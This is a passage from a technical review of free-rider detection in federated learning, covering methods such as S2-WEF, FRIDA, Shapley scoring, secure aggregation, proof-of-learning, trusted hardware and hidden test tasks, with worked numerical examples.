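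When Nakamura ran S2-WEF with no free-riders, the server still flagged 8.8% of honest submissions on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With ten clients, this is close to one false positive per round, or about 44 over the 50 rounds on Adult and 78 over the 80 rounds on CIFAR-10. Clustering without the vote did worse, flagging almost 18% on both datasets.

These errors did little harm to the model. With no free-riders, S2-WEF lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. The errors would matter much more if the server penalised flagged clients. A consortium doesn't know in advance whether it has a free-rider, and if it has none, every flag is wrong.

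Non-IID data caused the worst results in the main experiment. The score of 0.861 came from noisy copies of the global model on unevenly divided Adult data, and one of the five runs accounted for almost all of the shortfall. If the other four scored about 0.98, as in similar settings, this run scored about 0.39. In that run, an honest client's matrix resembled the simulated one, so the server flagged that client. The network for Adult is small, and Nakamura suggests that its smaller matrix also contains less information for telling clients apart.

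Further tests used the forged tables on unevenly divided data. F1-scores stayed above 0.95 with up to 40% free-riders, and also when a different client free-rode in each round, a tactic that would defeat any method that relies on a client's history. With 5 to 50 clients, the lowest score was 0.979. However, the server compares every pair of clients, so 1,000 clients would require about 10,000 times as many comparisons as ten. The method therefore suits small groups of organisations better than large networks of phones.

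### What the method takes for granted

S2-WEF assumes that free-riders make up less than half of the clients, because the medians in steps 4 and 5 have to describe honest behaviour. Evidence is mixed for Nakamura's argument that a majority of free-riders would defeat its own purpose. In Chen and colleagues' experiments without a defence, nine of the ten clients were replaying free-riders, and they still obtained a digit model with 95.73% accuracy. Fraboni and colleagues' free-riders also got a working model when they made up 90% of clients. Free-riders on an easy task could therefore be in the majority without noticing that anything was wrong.

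The honest clients must also use the same network, or their matrices won't have the same shape. The server simulates only the difference between the two latest global models, so a free-rider could replay an older difference, which might look less like the simulated matrix. The server also has the old models and could simulate several differences, but each additional one would make it more likely that an honest client's matrix resembles a simulated one.

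A more serious gap is that S2-WEF scores the matrices but never checks them against the updates. A client that once trained honestly could save its matrix and resend it with a fake update. Nakamura describes a more elaborate attack, in which a client learns what honest matrices look like and produces new ones, and proposes that the server choose the layer at random so that the client can't prepare. This works only if the server reveals the layer after the client has received the global model, and even then a client could save matrices for every layer during its honest rounds. The server could also check whether the weights with high counts are the ones that changed most in the update.

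None of the five fakes involves any training. A client that trains on a tenth of its data can produce a genuine matrix with a tenth of the computation, and neither version of the method has been tested against such a client.

### Free-riders that work together

Collusion weakens any method that compares clients with each other. If three of ten clients send similar matrices, they shift the average towards their own and look less unusual. The similarity score in S2-WEF resists this better because the server makes the simulated matrix itself. *PASS* (2022) criticises earlier defences for assuming that free-riders are a minority, but it has clients audit each other's updates, so colluding auditors could approve each other's fakes.

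Colluding clients that build fake updates from the same material also leave evidence, because their updates may resemble each other more than independent training would explain. Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2025) apply correlation analysis to this problem in *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding attacks*.

Suppose 36% of the variance in an honest update's values comes from a part that all clients share, and 64% from a part that depends on the client's own data. The correlation between two honest updates is then 0.36. Two plain replays are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the server detects them easily.

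Two free-riders can each add separate noise to the replay so that its variance matches an honest update's. With ten clients, averaging shrinks the variance of the clients' own parts from 0.64 to 0.064. If the shared part barely changes between rounds, the replay has a variance of 0.36 + 0.064 = 0.424, and the noise adds the remaining 0.576. The correlation between the two fakes is therefore 0.424, compared with 0.36 for two honest clients. With 100 clients, the clients' own parts add only 0.0064 to the replay's variance, and the fakes' correlation falls to about 0.366.

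A network with 200,000 parameters is large enough for the server to measure such differences precisely. But the correlation between honest clients' updates varies from pair to pair. Two hospitals in the same city may treat similar patients, and the correlation between their updates could easily be 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch the noisy replays would also flag these two hospitals.

Two colluders may also want to keep their noise from harming the model. If one adds random numbers and the other subtracts the same numbers, the noise cancels in the average. But the correlation between their updates is then 0.424 − 0.576 = −0.15, which is easy to spot when honest clients' updates are positively correlated.

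## Can the server check whether a client's data helped, even when updates are hidden?

A server can examine the statistics of a client's update for signs of training. It can also look for evidence about the client's data by checking whether the client learned particular examples, what mix of examples it holds, or whether its update made the global model more accurate. These checks normally require seeing each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents, so some researchers test groups of clients instead.

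### Planted examples and inferred labels

Recasens and colleagues' detector, FRIDA ("free-rider detection using privacy attacks"), consists of four tests that a server can run separately. Two use membership inference, an attack that works out whether a model learned from a particular record. The other two use property inference, an attack that estimates an overall feature of a dataset, here its mix of labels.

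For the membership tests, the server needs some labelled data of its own. In each round it sends all clients the same 100 examples, called canaries, which they must train on after their own data. The loss test measures each returned model's errors on the canaries. Honest clients have just trained on them, so a free-rider's errors should stand out.

The cosine test instead compares the directions of model changes. The server calculates how each canary alone would change the model, and does the same for 100 examples that the clients never received. In a very large network these changes are almost at right angles, so an honest update should point slightly towards the canaries and not towards the other examples. If a statistical test finds no difference between the two groups, the server flags the client.

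The property tests need no real data. The server trains on random noise to learn how each label affects the last layer of the network, and then estimates each client's label mix from its update. The consistency test compares this estimate with the one from the previous round. Honest clients' estimates all vary by a similar amount, while a free-rider's may vary by a larger or smaller amount.

The diversity test checks whether a client's mix is a blend of the group's mix and an even one. Suppose the group's patients divide 40/30/20/10 among four diagnoses. A free-rider that adds noise to last round's average might appear to have 32.5/27.5/22.5/17.5, which is halfway between the group's mix and an even one. No such blend matches a heart clinic where 85% of patients have the same diagnosis. But an honest general hospital with typical patients would fit such a blend almost as well as the free-rider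 does.

Every test except the cosine test flags clients whose score is more than one standard deviation from the group's mean. The average squared distance from the mean is by definition one standard deviation squared, so this rule, like the one in WEF-Defense, flags at least one client in practically every round. All of the reported F1-scores come from runs with at least one free-rider, so they don't show how many clients the tests would flag in a group with no free-riders.

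### FRIDA against simpler detectors

In the main experiment, eight clients held 4,000 photos each. One sent the elaborate fake that imitates the length and angle of honest updates. The last column shows a simpler detector that compares only the lengths of the updates.

| Data | Loss | Cosine | Consistency | Diversity | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
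| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, even | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, moderately uneven | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, the consistency test was no more useful than flagging all eight clients in every round, which would give an F1-score of 0.22. The diversity test was the most reliable and was nearly perfect on CIFAR-100. Recasens and colleagues suggest that more labels give the server more information for telling clients apart.

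The FRIDA paper concludes that its method matches or beats simpler detectors in nearly all scenarios, but its results are more mixed. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, length alone did better than all four tests. It also did better in four of the six CIFAR-10 settings where the same network faced simpler fakes (noisy copies of the global model and noisy replays).

FRIDA's advantage was clearer with 100 clients, a smaller network and evenly divided data. With 10, 20 or 40 free-riders, the cosine test scored between 0.90 and 0.97. STD-DAGMM, the detector by Lin and colleagues, scored at most 0.71 with 10 free-riders and at most 0.05 with 40. The cosine test's score stays high as the number of free-riders grows because it judges each client separately, while most other detectors compare a client with the group. STD-DAGMM also took 16.6 seconds of server time per round, compared with about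 two seconds for the cosine test and 0.3 for the property tests.

A free-rider with some computing power can cheat the cosine test by training only on the canaries. In the main setting, an honest client makes one pass over its 4,000 photos and three over the 100 canaries, so a client that trains only on the canaries does about 7% of the work. Recasens and colleagues found that the cosine test did not detect such a client, but the loss test did.

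### Using a privacy attack as a safeguard

Membership and property inference are normally threats to clients' privacy. An attacker could use membership inference to learn whether a particular patient's record was in a hospital's data. The canary tests reveal little on their own, because the server supplied the examples, but a server that can run them could run the same attack on other records. The server also needs canaries that it is allowed to show to every client, which would be hard to find if the only suitable examples are confidential.

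The property tests reveal information about clients more directly, since they estimate the label mix of every client, honest or not. In a hospital consortium, they would estimate the mix of diagnoses at each hospital. Recasens and colleagues call this a direct trade-off and say that clients should know about the tests and agree to them. They also suggest using two servers, one that knows the clients' identities and one that sees their updates. This protects clients only if the servers don't share what they know.

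Clients can instead add random noise to their updates under differential privacy, which limits how much an update can reveal about any single record. The membership tests stopped working with this noise. Even at the weakest protection level, with one free-rider among eight clients, none scored above 0.25, hardly better than flagging every client. The property tests, which Recasens and colleagues describe as robust to this noise, held up against some kinds of fake update but not others. At the same protection level, the diversity test scored 0.98 against noisy copies of the global model but only 0.30 against noisy replays.

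### Scoring each client's contribution

A server can also measure how much each client improves the model and suspect the clients whose scores are close to zero. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes three families of scoring methods. The first relies on what clients report about themselves, such as dataset size. The second scores each update on its own, either by its accuracy on the server's test set or by its similarity to the global model. The third uses game theory to compare groups of clients.

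Suppose hospitals A and B train honestly on similar data, while C is a free-rider. The global model starts the round with 70% accuracy on the server's test set. The server averages the updates of every possible group of clients and tests each resulting model. For simplicity, assume that C's unchanged model doesn't weaken the average.

| Updates included | C returns the model unchanged | C replays last round's update |
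|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| A, or B | 76% | 76% |
| C | 70% | 75% |
| A and B | 78% | 78% |
| A and C, or B and C | 76% | 77% |
| A, B and C | 78% | 78% |

If the server tests each update alone, A and B each gain 6 points. C gains nothing if it returns the model unchanged, but it gains 5 points if it sends a replay, which makes it look almost as useful as the honest hospitals.

Leave-one-out scoring compares the full group with the group minus one client. If C replays, it scores 78 − 78 = 0, while A and B score 78 − 77 = 1 each. This exposes the free-rider, but it gives the honest hospitals only 2 of the 8 points the group gained, because either could mostly replace the other. If A and B held identical data, both might score zero, like C.

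The Shapley value, which Qian and colleagues used to decide which clients to block, avoids this by letting the clients join in every possible order. A client's score is the average gain when it joins. If C replays, the calculation is:

| Order of joining | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 1 |
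| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The scores add up to the full 8 points, but C receives a quarter of them for an update it copied from the others. If C had returned the model unchanged, the scores would have been 4, 4 and 0. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly only if each client produced its own update, and the server doesn't know whether they did.

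The number of groups to test also doubles with each additional client, from 1,023 with ten clients to 32,767 with 15, so practical methods only estimate the value. All of these scores depend on the test set. If it contains no examples of a rare disease, a hospital that specialises in that disease could score as badly as a free-rider. The scores also let the server rank the clients' data, and a company might not want a competitor to see that ranking.

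### A score without test data

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation* replaces the test set with a measure of how varied an update is. The score uses the last layer of the network, which has one row of weights per class:

1. The server takes the matrix M of changes in that layer and multiplies it by its own transpose to get a square matrix, A = M·Mᵀ, with one row and column per class.
2. It divides A by the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues p₁, p₂ and so on then add up to 1, and each is the share of the update that lies along one independent direction.
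3. It calculates the von Neumann entropy, S = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …).

The idea is that a client with a wide range of examples changes the model in many directions, which gives its update a higher entropy. With four classes, an update spread equally over four directions has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. If 97% of the update lies along one direction and 1% along each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. A second version of the method combines the entropy with a measure of how closely each class's weights moved with the global model, and relies more on whichever signal gives a more stable ranking of clients between rounds.

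The scores mostly agreed with the accuracy each client could reach by training alone. The combined version's correlation with that accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 0.40 on handwriting data split by its real authors.

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues tested free-rider detection with five clients, one of which was a free-rider that padded a tiny dataset with copies. The server flagged clients whose scores were far from the median. In runs of 200 rounds, it identified the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and later stages. In the first 50 rounds, it often missed the free-rider and sometimes flagged an honest client, probably because the clients' scores were still close together. A free-rider that only needs a reasonably good model could leave before the server detects it.

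The test also used a client that does train, though only on a few examples. A matrix of random numbers has nearly equal eigenvalues, so its entropy is close to the maximum. A free-rider that sends random numbers could therefore outscore honest clients on entropy alone. The combined version should penalise random numbers because they don't move with the global model, but it may not penalise replays because they do move with it.

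### Inflated scores

Xu and colleagues showed that a client with poor data can deliberately raise its score. They used ten clients and made the one with the lowest score the attacker. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photos in 200 classes, the server scored clients by their models' accuracy on the server's own data. The attacker rose from last place to second, whereas noisy replays gained it no places. Its score was 10.8% of the total, barely more than an equal share of 10%, which suggests that the scores were close together and easy to reorder.

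The attack worked against all five scoring methods tested, including leave-one-out and a Shapley method. The global model's accuracy stayed within about 1% of the best result, so a server that monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack. None of the six countermeasures tested was adequate. If a consortium divides its profits by contribution score, an inflated score takes money from the clients with good data.

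### How secure aggregation hides an update

All the methods so far inspect individual updates. Secure aggregation hides them by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose hospital A's update is +2 and B's is −1. The hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 7. A adds it and sends 9, and B subtracts it and sends −8. The server adds these and gets 1, the correct sum, without seeing either update.

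Real protocols use a different random number, or mask, for every parameter. They also use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. Each pair of clients generates its masks from a shared secret. Two clients are too few in practice, because B can subtract its own update from the sum to find A's.

Hospital C now joins with an update of +6, and each pair of hospitals shares a mask: 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

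| Hospital | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +7 +4 | 13 |
| B | −1 | −7 +5 | −3 |
| C | +6 | −4 −5 | −3 |

The three values add up to 7, the same total as the updates. But if C drops out before sending its value, the server gets 13 − 3 = 10, although A's and B's updates add up to 1. The extra 9 is the sum of the two masks that C's value would have cancelled.

The server could ask A and B for the masks they shared with C, but *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) points out that more clients may drop out during this recovery, which would require another recovery, and so on. Each client therefore splits its secret key into pieces in advance and gives a piece to each of the others. In a three-client example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two pieces are enough to rebuild a key. If C disappears, A and B send the server their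 pieces of C's key, and the server calculates the leftover masks and subtracts them.

This creates a new problem if C was only slow, because once the server knows the masks 4 and 5, it can add them to C's late value of −3 and read C's update, +6. *Flamingo* explains the usual solution, in which every client adds a second, private mask and shares pieces of that too. The other clients then help remove the pair masks of each client that dropped out and the private mask of each client that arrived. They must never do both for the same client, but a dishonest server could try to trick them into it by telling some that C dropped out and others that it arrived.

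### Who pays for a dropout

The remaining clients therefore have to stay after they finish training to do recovery work. *LightSecAgg* identifies rebuilding masks as a major bottleneck for large groups. *Flamingo* assigns the recovery to a few randomly chosen clients, so the others can leave once they have sent their updates. With *Flamingo*, training a network on a larger set of handwritten characters took about 40 minutes, compared with roughly 3.5 hours under the best earlier protocol.

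Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, calculate the least that the clients must send during recovery. Suppose there are N clients, S of them fail to help with the recovery, and the updates must stay secret even if the server conspires with T clients. In almost all cases, the minimum total is

(N − S) / (N − S − T)

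times the size of an update. With N = 10 and T = 3, each client sends a seventh of an update if everyone helps. If five clients don't help, each of the other five has to send half an update, and if seven don't, the recovery fails. The total doesn't depend on how many clients missed the earlier upload. A client that sends its update and then skips the recovery therefore makes the others do more, even though its own update counts.

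Secure aggregation also protects free-riders. If client C returns the global model unchanged, its update is 0 and the masked value it sends is −9, which looks as random as any other value. The server can't run FRIDA or test C's model on the server's data. It can't use leave-one-out scoring either, because that needs the sum with and without C, and the difference between those sums is the update that secure aggregation hides.

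### Testing groups

A compromise is to let the server see the summed updates of small groups of clients. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples to find a few infected people with fewer tests. In an example with five clients, one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4 and another contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If both groups' models perform badly, client 2 is probably the cause. If only the first does, the cause is probably client 1 or 4.

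In the experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 examples of its own, sorted the groups into clusters and treated the best cluster as clean. It then used the pattern of results to calculate which clients were probably malicious. The testing took one round, which used about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation.

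The overlaps between groups must not let the server isolate any client's model. If one group contained clients 1, 2 and 3 and another only 2 and 3, the server could subtract the sums to get client 1's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups for which every combination of sums involves at least four clients, so each client has the privacy of secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15.

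The experiments tested FedGT on clients that deliberately mislabelled their data, not on free-riders. With five such clients relabelling photos of horses as deer, the global model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer without a defence and 5.3% with the more effective version of FedGT. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.1% to 76.5%. On skin images, where clients' data differed more, this version removed too many honest clients, and accuracy in the one run without attackers was 60.7% instead of 63.3%.

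Free-riders would probably be harder to find this way. Mislabelled data pull a group's model in the wrong direction, but a free-rider that returns the model unchanged only shortens its group's step by a quarter. A replay may not lower the group's accuracy at all.

### Learning from groups that change

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) describes a method, QI, that needs no special groups. It uses the fact that many servers pick different clients in each round and know which ones they picked. The global model normally improves less and less as training goes on, and QI scores clients when a round breaks this pattern.

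Suppose three rounds improve accuracy by 5, 1 and 3 percentage points. Because the third round improved accuracy more than the second, the server adds one to the score of each client in the third round and subtracts one from the score of each client in the second. If a round makes the model worse, the server subtracts one from the score of every client in that round. Over many rounds, a client with poor data should end up with a low score.

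QI is one of the few methods tested on free-riders under secure aggregation. The free-riders sent updates of zero for 100 rounds. With five clients, two per round, the free-rider's average score was between −13 and −25 on four combinations of task and network, compared with about −4 for honest clients. With 100 clients, ten per round, the free-rider scored better than the average honest client on two of the four combinations. Each client took part in only about ten rounds and shared the credit or blame with nine others each time.

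Pejó and colleagues regard their result as a privacy leak, "a bug, rather than a feature". Secure aggregation is supposed to hide individual clients, yet the server can rank the quality of their data without breaking any encryption. The researchers suggest hiding who took part in each round, or having every client take part every time. Either change would also remove the information QI relies on to find free-riders.

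*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) combines FedGT and QI for organisations that take part in every round. The clients form overlapping groups, as in FedGT, and the server applies QI's scoring rules to comparisons between groups, within and across rounds. The table shows F1-scores after 20 rounds with five malicious clients out of 15. The last column gives the scores for a simple comparison of each client's own model with the group's update, which secure aggregation would not allow.

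| Data | QI rules on groups | FedGT in every round | Individual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin images, uneven | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

On uneven data, the combined method did better than a check with access to individual models, and it ranked clients by data quality more accurately than leave-one-out, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.61 on CIFAR-10. But the malicious clients again trained on mislabelled data, and nobody has shown that the method finds clients that send zeros or replays.

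*Detect & Score* acknowledges that testing in every round also weakens the privacy guarantee. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server can combine sums from different rounds as if they came from the same one. Suppose five clients take turns sitting out, and the server sees the sum of the other four models each time. After five rounds, it can add the five sums and divide by four to get the approximate total for all clients. Subtracting the sum that excluded a particular client then leaves approximately that client's model. Designing groups that prevent this over a whole training run is still an open problem.

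## Can clients be made to show evidence of their work?

If an update alone doesn't reveal whether a client trained, the server can request a record of the training. Nakamura's server requests a limited record, tables of weight changes. Training software can keep a much fuller record, the log, on the client's machine, but the server sees it only if the client sends it.

### What a log can confirm

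In the hospital example, hospital A's log for one round should show 300 steps, or five passes over its 600 examples. A detailed log would contain these entries:

| Entry | What it can confirm | What a client can hide by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | The client did the agreed amount of training | Training on 60 examples, which takes only 30 steps |
| Loss after each step | The model improved on some dataset | Errors that never fell |
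| Timestamps | The training took a plausible time and happened during the round | A run too short for real training |
| Hardware use | The processor was busy | An idle machine |
| Dataset version | The client used the same data as before | A switch to a smaller or older dataset |

The dataset version is often a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash.

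The log entries are more useful when checked against each other. If each of hospital A's 300 steps takes 0.2 seconds, the timestamps should cover about a minute and the processor should be busy throughout. The first loss value in each round should also fall as training goes on, because it measures the latest global model on the client's own data. But the log is a file on the client's computer, so a free-rider can take one from a round in which it did train, change the dates and send it again. A consistent log is therefore only weak evidence that a client trained, though inconsistent entries are good evidence against it.

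### Reasons to refuse

An honest client may have good reasons to keep its logs private. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026) point out that metadata, like updates, can reveal information about private data. Their paper, *SoK*, surveys systems in which devices outsource training to other machines. The number of training examples a hospital reports could show a competitor how many patients it treats for a disease. Timings and hardware records reveal a company's computing capacity, and its settings and data preparation may be trade secrets.

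A client's refusal to send logs is weak evidence of free-riding. Suppose that 5% of clients free-ride and all of them refuse, while 10% of honest clients refuse to protect confidentiality. Out of 1,000 clients, 50 free-riders and 95 honest clients refuse, so about two in three refusals come from honest clients. The share of free-riders among refusers could be even lower, because a free-rider that can forge a log doesn't need to refuse.

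If a contract requires logs, refusing to provide them is a breach, whatever the reason. The server can learn more by offering a less intrusive option, such as showing the log to an independent auditor instead of the other members. A client that worries only about competitors should accept this. One that rejects every option looks more suspicious, though its lawyers may forbid any disclosure.

### Signed records

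Digital signatures make it harder for a client to change its account later. Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, build on FactSheets, a format for documenting how an AI service was made. Their system works as follows:

1. Each participant creates a private key for signing records and a public key that others use to check its signatures.
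2. The project's owner signs the specification, which sets the model, the averaging method and the training settings. The server and each client sign the version they are using.
3. Each client signs a hash of its raw data and a note of where the data came from. After preparing the data for training, it signs a new hash and a description of the preparation.
4. In each round, the server signs a record of what it sent, and the client signs a record of what it received. After training, the client signs its settings, the hash of its data and its update.
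5. The server signs a list of the updates it used.

All these records go into a shared ledger that makes later changes detectable. Software checks them against the owner's rules, such as a requirement that every client use the agreed learning rate, and puts the results on a single sheet for an auditor. In the prototype, German cities trained a model to sort citizens' proposals by topic. One client's records listed 703 training examples with their hash, and the server's records showed 43.7% accuracy in round 2.

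An auditor would now notice if the server and client gave conflicting accounts of what they exchanged. But a client can still sign a record of one pass over 703 examples without doing any training. The hash proves only that the file hasn't changed, not what it contains. An auditor could check the record by repeating the training, but would need the client's data. Baracaldo and colleagues leave the trade-off between privacy and transparency to future research, and they don't measure their system's overhead.

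Alkharsh and colleagues demonstrated the same limit on Raspberry Pi computers. Message authentication detected tampering with a result, but it couldn't show that the sender had done the required computation. A hospital that hires a contractor to train on its behalf could unknowingly sign a fake update.

### Public records with deposits

A consortium can agree on who keeps its ledger, but strangers may not trust any one member to do so. Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The server first publishes the rules and puts money into a reward pool. Each round then works as follows:

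1. A client pays a deposit to reserve a place.
2. It trains, stores its update outside the blockchain and publishes the update's hash.
3. The server collects the updates, discards those with the wrong format, scores the rest and averages those with positive scores.
4. It publishes the hash of the new global model together with the scores and refunds, and clients can then claim their money.

A client that reserves a place loses its deposit if it publishes no update or if nobody can retrieve the update. This makes skipping a round expensive, but a client whose connection fails also loses its deposit.

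Balla and Lalis tested the system with up to 200 clients on images of handwritten digits. With 200 clients and 12 rounds, it needed 5,026 blockchain transactions and 829.7 million units of gas, which measures computing and storage work on Ethereum-type blockchains. Reserving places and publishing hashes accounted for 87% of the gas, or about 300,000 units per client per round. The stored models and updates took up 144.9 MiB, compared with 0.163 MiB for their hashes. The test ran on a local copy of a blockchain, so it didn't measure the delays of a public network.

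The gas cost doesn't depend on model size, but the storage does. With the 62-million-parameter model that Recasens and colleagues used, which takes up about 250 MB, the same run would need roughly 600 GB of storage.

AuditFL makes server and client actions traceable, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained. A client that sends random numbers in the right format gets its deposit back, though it probably earns no reward. A client that replays the previous round could earn a reward, because the suggested scoring rule rewards any update that improves the model on the server's test data. Clients can also retrieve stored updates by their hashes, so a free-rider could copy another client's update before the deadline and add a little noise to give it a different hash.

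### Repeating part of the training

The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat some of the steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a scheme for this, in which the trainer saves four things:

- a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals
- a list of the examples used in each step
- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate

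The verifier finds the largest changes between consecutive checkpoints in each pass over the data. It loads the checkpoint before each of these changes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It accepts small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. In tests on CIFAR-10, the difference after a single step was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After a full training run, it was over 95% of that distance, so the verifier has to check short stretches of training.

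Suppose hospital A saves a checkpoint every ten steps and the verifier repeats the ten-step interval with the largest change in each of the five passes. The verifier then does 50 of the 300 steps, a sixth of the hospital's work. Hospital A saves 30 checkpoints per round, which would take about 7.5 GB with the 62-million-parameter model.

The greater cost is to privacy, because the verifier needs the actual examples. It repeats a sixth of each pass, so if hospital A shuffles its data before each pass, the share of its records that the verifier sees in one round is on average

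1 − (1 − 1/6)⁵ = 0.60

After checking ten rounds, the verifier would have seen practically all 600 records.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) challenges this by examining forged proofs that pass verification although they contain steps no honest training could produce. If a verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can do real training for those and invent the smaller ones.

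### Checking steps without seeing the data

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by choosing the steps at random and repeating them under secure multi-party computation. This technique splits the data into pieces among several computers, which calculate the result together though none of them can read the data.

Before training, each client publishes hashes of the examples it will use. After each step, it publishes a hash of its gradient, the change in the model that the step calls for. The system draws the steps to check only after the client has published these hashes, so the client can't prepare for them. A committee of computers repeats each chosen step and compares its gradient with the client's. If the difference is too large, the system excludes the client's gradient and the client loses a deposit. The method works alongside secure aggregation, because the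 committee reveals only whether a gradient passed.

The tests covered three models, from a small image network to a language model with 600 million parameters. In one of the fakes, a client computed a new gradient only every second, fifth or tenth step and reused the old one in between. OPFL rejected every fake and no honest gradient. The tolerance for differences must be set carefully, though. When the researchers based it on only 20 honest steps, OPFL rejected 32.4% of honest gradients in a test with longer texts, but with 100 steps it rejected none.

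The table shows the estimated time for verification and averaging for five clients over 1,000 rounds. It includes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs for every step | 12,190 |
| Repeating every step | 1,920 |
| Repeating 10% of steps | 192 |
| Repeating 5% of steps | 96 |
| Repeating 1% of steps | 19 |

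These times come from different machines and leave out communication. The network had only 61,700 parameters and each client trained on one image per round, yet repeating a single step took about 0.4 seconds. Hospital A would do 300 larger steps in every round. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) also uses occasional checks because proofs of training take a lot of computation. However, with a 1% chance of being checked each round, a client that skips training for 100 rounds has a 37% chance of never being checked in any of them.

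OPFL verifies that a gradient follows from the examples the client committed to. It doesn't check the examples themselves, so a client could commit to invented ones.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. In a process called attestation, the hardware measures the program's code at startup and signs the result, and the server compares it with the result it expects for the correct code. Intel's OpenFL uses attestation to check clients' code before accepting their updates.

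*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) argues that attestation at start-up isn't enough. It shows which program the client loaded, but not what data the program used or how it trained the model. It also depends on secret keys, which attackers have repeatedly extracted from protected areas. A client that extracts the key to its own connection could send any update and still appear to be running the approved code.

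ExclaveFL instead has the hardware sign a record each time the data or the model changes. The record contains hashes of the input, the code and the output. If hospital A prepares its 600 examples and then trains on them, the output hash in the first record must match the data hash in the second. If it trains on only 60 of them, the hashes differ and an auditor can see the mismatch. The records would also show if a client had skipped a round or a preparation step. The method works even if the client can read everything in the protected area, because only the hardware handles the signing keys.

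ExclaveFL reduced training speed by less than 12%, but the researchers measured this on existing AMD processors, using a version with slightly weaker security. The full design needs changes to the processor's firmware, which only the manufacturer can make. Every client would also need suitable hardware.

Google has moved training off the clients. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Only programs listed in a public log can get the decryption keys, and they run in protected areas on Google's servers. Google already uses the system to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones no longer train, so they can't skip training or slow it down, but they can still withhold data or upload fake data. Hospitals that can't legally send records elsewhere may be unable to use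 such a system, even with encryption.

Like repeating training steps, attestation can't detect a client that trains on invented data, as in *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*. The approved code will process the data correctly, and the hardware will sign valid records of it. Detecting such a client requires evidence of where the data came from, such as a hospital's admission records, and a hash can't provide that.

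### Hidden test tasks

A server can occasionally give clients a task whose result it can check, instead of asking them for evidence. In *FLET*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate such test tasks from reference datasets and mix them with the real training tasks, so clients don't know which kind they have received. The server uses the test tasks to identify free-riders and penalizes them. The researchers argue that checking every client in every round, as most detectors do, takes a lot of resources and does little to deter free-riding.

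FLET treats this as a game in which only the server knows the type of each task. In a simplified version, suppose a client saves 1 unit by not training, loses 20 if caught, and is always caught when the task is a test. If more than 5% of tasks are tests, a free-rider loses more on average than it saves. But if every client trains honestly, the server gains nothing from testing and would rather stop, and then clients can free-ride safely again.

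If a test costs the server 2 units and the server keeps the penalties, the game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which 5% of tasks are tests and clients free-ride on 10% of tasks. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour alone. In this example, testing reduces free-riding but does not end it.

FLET's full model also lets the server choose what to reveal about a task's requirements, which affects whether clients suspect a test. Guo, Wang and colleagues derive the equilibria under different conditions and give an algorithm that steers the server and clients towards them. They report that in their experiments FLET suppressed free-riding and left both better off.

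The approach works only if clients cannot recognise a test, since a free-rider that can will train only when tested. If the server supplies the test data, a client with no data of its own can also pass. Colluding clients could compare their tasks and notice when one differs. The server can prevent this by giving every client the same test at the same time, but that round then does not improve the global model.

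## How do open networks that pay strangers to train language models deal with free-riders?

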